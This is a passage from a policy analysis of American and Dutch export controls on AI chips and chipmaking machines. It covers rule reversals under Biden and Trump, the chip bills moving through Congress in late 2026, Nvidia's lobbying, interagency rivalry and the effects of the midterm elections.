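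Timing alone cannot explain why the Diffusion Rule was abandoned, although its late arrival made that easier. The Biden administration announced a second rule in its last days, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. That rule requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer is trusted or the factory can show otherwise. Trump's officials kept it and tightened it in November 2026.

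The foundry rule mainly restricts Chinese designers who want foreign factories to make their chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule also restricted American sales to friendly countries. That probably explains why only the foundry rule survived. But the foundry rule still ranks allies. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify for one of its trusted categories and face immediate disruption unless the bureau has approved them individually.

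### Reversals within one presidency

The Diffusion Rule was the main measure reversed between presidencies. The second Trump administration has reversed more of its own measures than of its predecessor's, often quickly. Its licence requirement for the H20 blocked sales for about three months. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the affiliates rule on hold six weeks after it took effect. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days.

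The US presumption of denial for exports of H200-class chips to China stayed in place for nearly a year after Trump replaced Biden. Trump announced its end in December 2025. By November 2026, his treasury secretary was saying that China should get nothing better than an H100.

Policy has therefore changed more within the second Trump term than between Biden and Trump. But the countrywide chip controls have been through only one change of president, so this is weak evidence about changes of government in general. Trump also reversed himself over ZTE in his first term, while Biden's officials tightened the chip controls roughly once a year and rarely loosened them. A president's negotiating style may affect policy more than a change of president does.

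Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend, with the bureau expanding its controls since 2022 "in fits and starts". This fairly describes the number of controls, but the H200 decision and the Emirati upgrade both loosened controls, so a company planning a particular sale would learn little from the trend.

### Bills in Congress

Officials can suspend a rule in a day, but repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. Members of both parties want to put several controls into law, and their bills were at the following stages on 4 December 2026:

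| Bill | Main effect | Support so far | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled equipment | House vote of 369–22 in January 2026 | Not yet law; the Senate has not passed it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | House committee vote of 42–2 in January 2026 on an earlier version | Cleared for the final defence bill |
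| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Part of the Senate's defence bill | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | Part of the Senate's defence bill | Cleared for the final defence bill, with softer limits on servicing |

According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last obstacle in the negotiations was the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave it on 3 December. Both chambers still have to pass the final bill and Trump has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

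The OVERWATCH Act became much stronger after it was introduced. The original bill gave Congress 30 days to block a chip licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could veto that resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. The current version bans sales directly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) described the ban as permanent in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but Eastland later reported that it would last at least 18 months.

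The MATCH Act became weaker. Foreign companies will need American permission to service restricted machines in China but will not face an outright ban. The US government therefore keeps control over servicing, which was probably the bill's most effective part, and a future administration could license the work.

About 94% of House members who voted on the Remote Access Security Act supported it, and the sponsors of the other bills come from both parties. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsors the OVERWATCH Act with Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most left-wing Democrats. He put it into the Senate defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), months before the scandal at Nvidia.

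But lawmakers risk little by voting for a bill that may never become law. The House passed its own defence bill without comparable chip provisions, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a related measure removed from that year's bill. The scandal then made opposition more awkward. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors citing the scandal to demand action. The sponsors already wanted these controls, but their success may be partly due to events that had little to do with the danger the chips pose.

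Some politicians reject the bills altogether. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that the new bills will help Chinese chipmakers in the same way, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia also helped Huawei, so American controls don't account for all of that growth.

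The satellite case also shows how long a statute can keep a control in place. Companies had complained for years before Congress, in its defence act for 2013, let the president move commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list. The main change took effect in 2014.

### Rival departments and Nvidia's lobbyists

The harm a government cites may depend partly on which department writes the rule. The Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, presented the H200 sales as good for the American technology industry. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the Remote Access Rule, which cites the danger of weapons and cyberattacks.

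Curi and Caputo (2026) explain in *Scoop* that a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. Commerce leads the committee and consults the Treasury when appropriate. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, State and Defense wanted to list Megaspeed, but they would have needed at least one more vote to overrule Commerce. In practice, however, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, reportedly told other officials that the decision was up to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

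Bessent and Lutnick both wanted to be treasury secretary and later clashed over trade, so their personal rivalry may exaggerate how far their departments differ on security. Departments also change sides. In January 2020 the Pentagon held up a Commerce proposal to tighten the Huawei controls because it worried that American chipmakers would lose revenue they needed for research.

Nvidia has been the most visible company lobbying against stricter controls. In 2025 it helped to remove a measure, the GAIN AI Act, that would have let American customers buy scarce chips before Chinese customers. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. Huang now said that the best chips should go to American companies, and that he didn't know the details of the bill.

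Nvidia has also changed its position on tracking chips. It and other members of an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking cannot work, although software that cooperative customers install may not stop smugglers.

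Nvidia's influence on enforcement is disputed. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the bureau's agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Commerce said it had followed proper procedure and that a person familiar with the investigation denied Nvidia had intervened.

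### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they can choose the subjects of hearings and issue subpoenas, and they have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip decisions. They will not have enough votes to override a veto, which takes 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump can therefore keep allowing chip sales unless he accepts a law that stops them or enough Republicans join the Democrats to override his veto.

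The election probably changed oversight more than it changed what Congress wants. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, and Mike Johnson, the current Republican speaker, both supported putting chip restrictions into the defence bill. Before the new Congress met, Republicans were also already asking Nvidia and Commerce Department officials to testify.

What voters want is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They may have been worried about jobs, electricity bills or a nearby data center, and the poll does not show whether they want H200s kept out of China. General attitudes to China have softened a little. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults considered China an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier, although 77% still had an unfavourable opinion of it.

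### Dutch policy under three governments

Dutch controls on chipmaking machines have been steadier than American ones, despite changes of government. Liesje Schreinemacher, from the centre-right VVD, announced the first controls on immersion lithography in 2023. A coalition that included Geert Wilders' far-right PVV took office in July 2024. Its trade minister, Reinette Klever of the PVV, brought two older ASML machines under Dutch licensing that September and added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The current government, led by Rob Jetten's centrist D66, opposes the MATCH Act but defends the Dutch licensing system.

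Dutch ministers from very different parties have kept the same instrument, a national licence that names no rival, and gradually applied it to more machines. One reason may be that the VVD has belonged to all three governments. Another is that the American demand hardly changed. Trump's officials pressed the Dutch over lithography in 2019, Biden's did in 2022 and 2023, and Congress is doing so now.

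### How much the two parties agree on

The votes in Congress and how long the Huawei controls have lasted suggest a bipartisan consensus. A sceptic can answer that the parties agree only that China is the rival, since people who all say they want to beat China have drawn opposite conclusions about selling it chips.

Successive US administrations seem to agree on more than the name of the interest. No administration since 2019 has wanted China to have EUV machines, and both Biden's and Trump's officials have tried to keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country. Both have cited military uses as a reason. Trump has repeatedly supported withholding Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubins, which the OVERWATCH Act would also keep from China.

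The Biden and Trump administrations agree that China is the rival and that its army is a danger, but they agree much less about older chips and how to treat allies. Biden's officials wanted the largest possible lead. Trump's H200 policy, under which nearly 880,000 chips have been licensed, is closer to the earlier sliding scale, which allowed a chip to be sold once it was old enough.

The OVERWATCH Act would postpone that dispute for Blackwell chips. If the ban takes effect in December 2026 and lasts only the minimum 18 months, it will end in June 2028, during the next presidential campaign. Blackwell will then be a four-year-old design, and Nvidia will have the same reason to seek permission to sell it as it had with the H200.
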